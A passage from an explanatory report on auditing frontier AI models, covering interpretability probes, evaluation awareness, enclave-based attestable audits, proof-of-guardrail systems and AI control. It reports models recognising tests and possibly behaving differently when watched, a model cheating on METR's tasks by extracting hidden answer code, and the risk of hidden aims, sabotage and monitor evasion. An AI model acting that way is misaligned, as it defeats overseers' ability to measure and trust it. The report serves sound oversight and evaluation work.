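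In all three studies, researchers detected something that was present. A probe that finds nothing is weaker evidence, because researchers fitted it to known examples of deception and it might miss kinds not among those examples. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* judges that current techniques can't reliably verify a model's inner workings to other parties, and notes that even developers find many properties of their own models difficult to verify.

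Some critics think behavioural tests are good enough when a developer combines them with a safety case, since aviation and medicine also operate without certainty. Seth and Sankarapu agree for narrow claims, such as how biased or robust a model is. But they reply that engineers understand how aircraft fail, and physics limits what an aircraft can do, whereas nobody has comparable knowledge of frontier models.

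Others object that looking inside models could create a new kind of false confidence. Sparse autoencoders, a once-promising tool for breaking activations into meaningful parts, have done worse than simple probes on some practical tasks. A probe could also give the same result every time while tracking something irrelevant to safety. Seth and Sankarapu consider this the strongest objection to their proposal, and respond by asking for three kinds of evidence that would be hard to fake together:

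- a probe that predicts when the model will show the claimed behaviour
- an experiment that alters parts of the model to see whether the behaviour depends on them
- a comparison of the model before and after safety training.

An outside body would set minimum scores in advance, and an evaluator would repeat the work in a secure environment and publish the outcome, whether pass or fail. The researchers think this is feasible for the first two kinds of evidence on models with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, but not yet on the largest models.

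The pilot would be worth running, but it wouldn't close the gap that motivates it. It covers only claims that an evaluator can test on a set of examples, such as "the model reliably refuses to help make biological weapons", which excludes claims like "the model has no hidden aims". Seth and Sankarapu say they would substantially revise their view if their three kinds of evidence turned out to be no better than well-designed behavioural tests, or if evaluators began routinely catching hidden objectives before release without examining the model's internals.

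### Models that recognise tests

Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software recognised when the cars were being tested and cut pollution during the test. AI models can also recognise tests, although usually nobody has programmed them to. In its system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI disclosed that the model showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra had.

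A model that recognises a test doesn't necessarily behave differently in it. How often the model suspects a test during ordinary work also matters. Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 90% of its tests. If it also suspected this in 90% of its ordinary tasks, it couldn't use the suspicion to tell the two apart. If it suspected this in only 1% of its ordinary tasks, it could behave well in most tests and differently with customers.

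Anthropic has tried to measure whether a model's suspicion that it is being tested affects what it does, using tools that read the model's internal states. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, these readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of whether this awareness improved or worsened the model's behavior, or by how much. Without that estimate, readers can't tell how far to discount the audit results.

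Some evidence also suggests that test recognition undermines tests less than one might expect. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports a study of models that often reason about what a test is meant to check. These models respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, so the tests made them look worse than they were. Models that did better in the tests also tended to do better in real use, which is good evidence that tests can still rank models on ordinary failures. It is weaker evidence about a model with a hidden aim, which would have a reason to do well in tests and might wait for a rare opportunity in real use.

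In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four frontier models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants, and found no confirmed cases. UK AISI cautions that its method might not catch a sophisticated model that attempts sabotage only when confident of success.

Cheating can make even a capability hard to measure. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which is the length of software task the model completes half the time, measured in hours of skilled human work. OpenAI had given METR the final model, its raw written reasoning, and a version without the usual safeguards. But METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same software. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

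| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left those attempts out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | More than 270 hours | Outside the range the tests can reliably measure |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. It still judged that the model couldn't fully automate AI research, based partly on the long-term trend in AI abilities and partly on other test scores OpenAI had shared. METR's judgement that the model lacked this capability therefore depended partly on the developer's evidence, even though METR had run its own tests with unusually good access.

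METR found it somewhat reassuring that the model misbehaved so openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would notice worse tendencies too. If future models showed much less bad behaviour, METR could become more worried, because those models might have learned to avoid detection instead of becoming safer.

Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that outside evaluators need access to model internals to deal with models that may recognise tests. Evaluators could then alter a model's activations, a technique called steering, for example to weaken its sense that it is being tested, and see whether its behaviour changes. Redwood Research suggests measuring how well a model can evade detection, including whether it can control its written reasoning, and trusting its alignment results less the better it is at evading. These measurements could also mislead, because a weak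 score is reassuring only if the model tried its best.

### Proving which model took which test

Secure hardware could settle the narrower question of whether a particular model took a particular test. Modern processors can create a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is an area that the computer's owner can't look into or alter. The hardware can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of exactly which software the enclave is running.

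Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed an audit around this technology:

1. The auditor and a regulator agree on the test's code and questions.
2. An enclave starts up and issues an attestation, which the auditor and the developer check before they send it anything.
3. The developer sends its model and the auditor sends the test, both encrypted. Neither sees the other's secrets.
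4. The enclave runs the test and signs a certificate linking the result to digital fingerprints of the model, the code and the questions. It publishes the certificate in a public log.
5. When a customer later uses the model, another enclave checks the model's fingerprint against the certificate and stops if they differ. The customer gets a signed record with each answer.

The fingerprint is a short code computed from all the model's numbers, and changing even one of them produces a different code. This would prevent a company from testing one version and selling another, whether deliberately or by mistake. It would also show exactly which version a finding applies to. Souly and colleagues, for example, tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5, and a customer currently has no way to tell how it differs from the model on sale.

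The prototype ran a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, at 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics chip. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues think chips with suitable security features could reduce the overhead to about five times the normal cost.

They also had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave. Their design lets a developer certify that the compressed version came from the full one, then use its results to approximate the full model's. But the compressed model answered 51.4% of general knowledge questions correctly, compared with 58.9% for the full model, although the two tests also differed in some other settings. A model close to a dangerous threshold might pass in compressed form when the full version would fail.

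Later systems focus on the link between the model and its answers. The system in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) checks the model's weights and settings against fixed fingerprints before loading it. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes signed proofs that tie each output to the model, the input and the standing instructions. Most customers can't use anything like this yet. *Beyond Training* (2026) found that neither Google's nor Amazon's main service for running AI models offered such proofs to customers, although both companies sell the underlying secure computing.

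A valid certificate does not show that the test was a good one. A test with one easy question would produce just as valid a certificate as a year of expert red teaming. If the model behaved well because it recognised the test, the certificate would still accurately record the good behaviour.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that proves a particular safety filter ran before an AI agent replied. The system caught all 210 simulated attempts to alter the filter, the proof or the reply. But one of the filters used in the experiments, Llama Guard 3, recognised only 54% of unsafe content. A customer could therefore receive a dangerous reply along with valid proof that the filter had run. A dishonest developer could also look for ways around the filter, because its code has to be public for the proof to work. Jin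 and colleagues warn against advertising such a proof as proof of safety.

Attestation also covers only the models that a company submits to it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the search for undeclared computing as a separate task. It proposes several independent layers of checks, including security features in chips, devices that monitor data traffic or power use, whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff. The whistleblower programmes and interviews could start fairly soon, but a determined government could probably get around the technical checks until researchers solve a long list of problems. Among experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board, the most optimistic thought hardware checks between states would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought they were impossible.

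Anyone relying on an attestation has to trust the company that made the hardware, and researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that readers can choose which manufacturer to trust. However, a flaw in any one manufacturer's hardware could then leak the model or the test.

### Approving what nobody can check

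An auditor who approves a claim that nobody can check may leave readers worse informed than if the auditor had said nothing. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden aim. An auditor reports finding none, and the reader, who assumes that auditors catch 80% of such aims, lowers the estimate to about 2%. If auditors catch only 10% of them, the estimate should be about 9%. A reader who never saw the report would have stayed at 10%, which is much closer to the right answer.

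The developer can't demonstrate the absence of a hidden aim either, but it can state how likely it thinks one is and why. In its August risk report, Anthropic calls severe, pervasive misalignment that it doesn't know about "very unlikely". It bases this on its experience with earlier models and with training processes designed to produce misalignment, on the training these models received, and on its assessment of their alignment. It also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. If both these models and earlier ones passed their tests because they recognised them, Anthropic's reasons support one another less than they seem to.

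An auditor could verify that Anthropic carried out the alignment assessment and reported the results accurately, and could judge whether the argument justifies the words "very unlikely". The auditor should issue a disclaimer of opinion on whether the model actually has a hidden aim. Seth and Sankarapu want laws to make a similar distinction by stating what behavioural tests can establish and setting a different standard for claims that a hidden property is absent.

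A developer can sometimes rely on claims about its safeguards instead of claims about the model's aims. In this approach, which researchers call AI control, the developer assumes that the model might be hostile and tries to show that monitors, restricted permissions and human review would stop it anyway. Auditors can attack those safeguards and count the attacks that succeed, as METR did at Anthropic and OpenAI.

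But this works only while monitors can catch what models do. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how AI systems might become harder to audit and monitor. By December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) had found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that allow models to be monitored were weakening, some faster than they had expected. An auditor who approves a monitoring system should therefore name the model it was monitoring, and attack the system again when the developer replaces that model.
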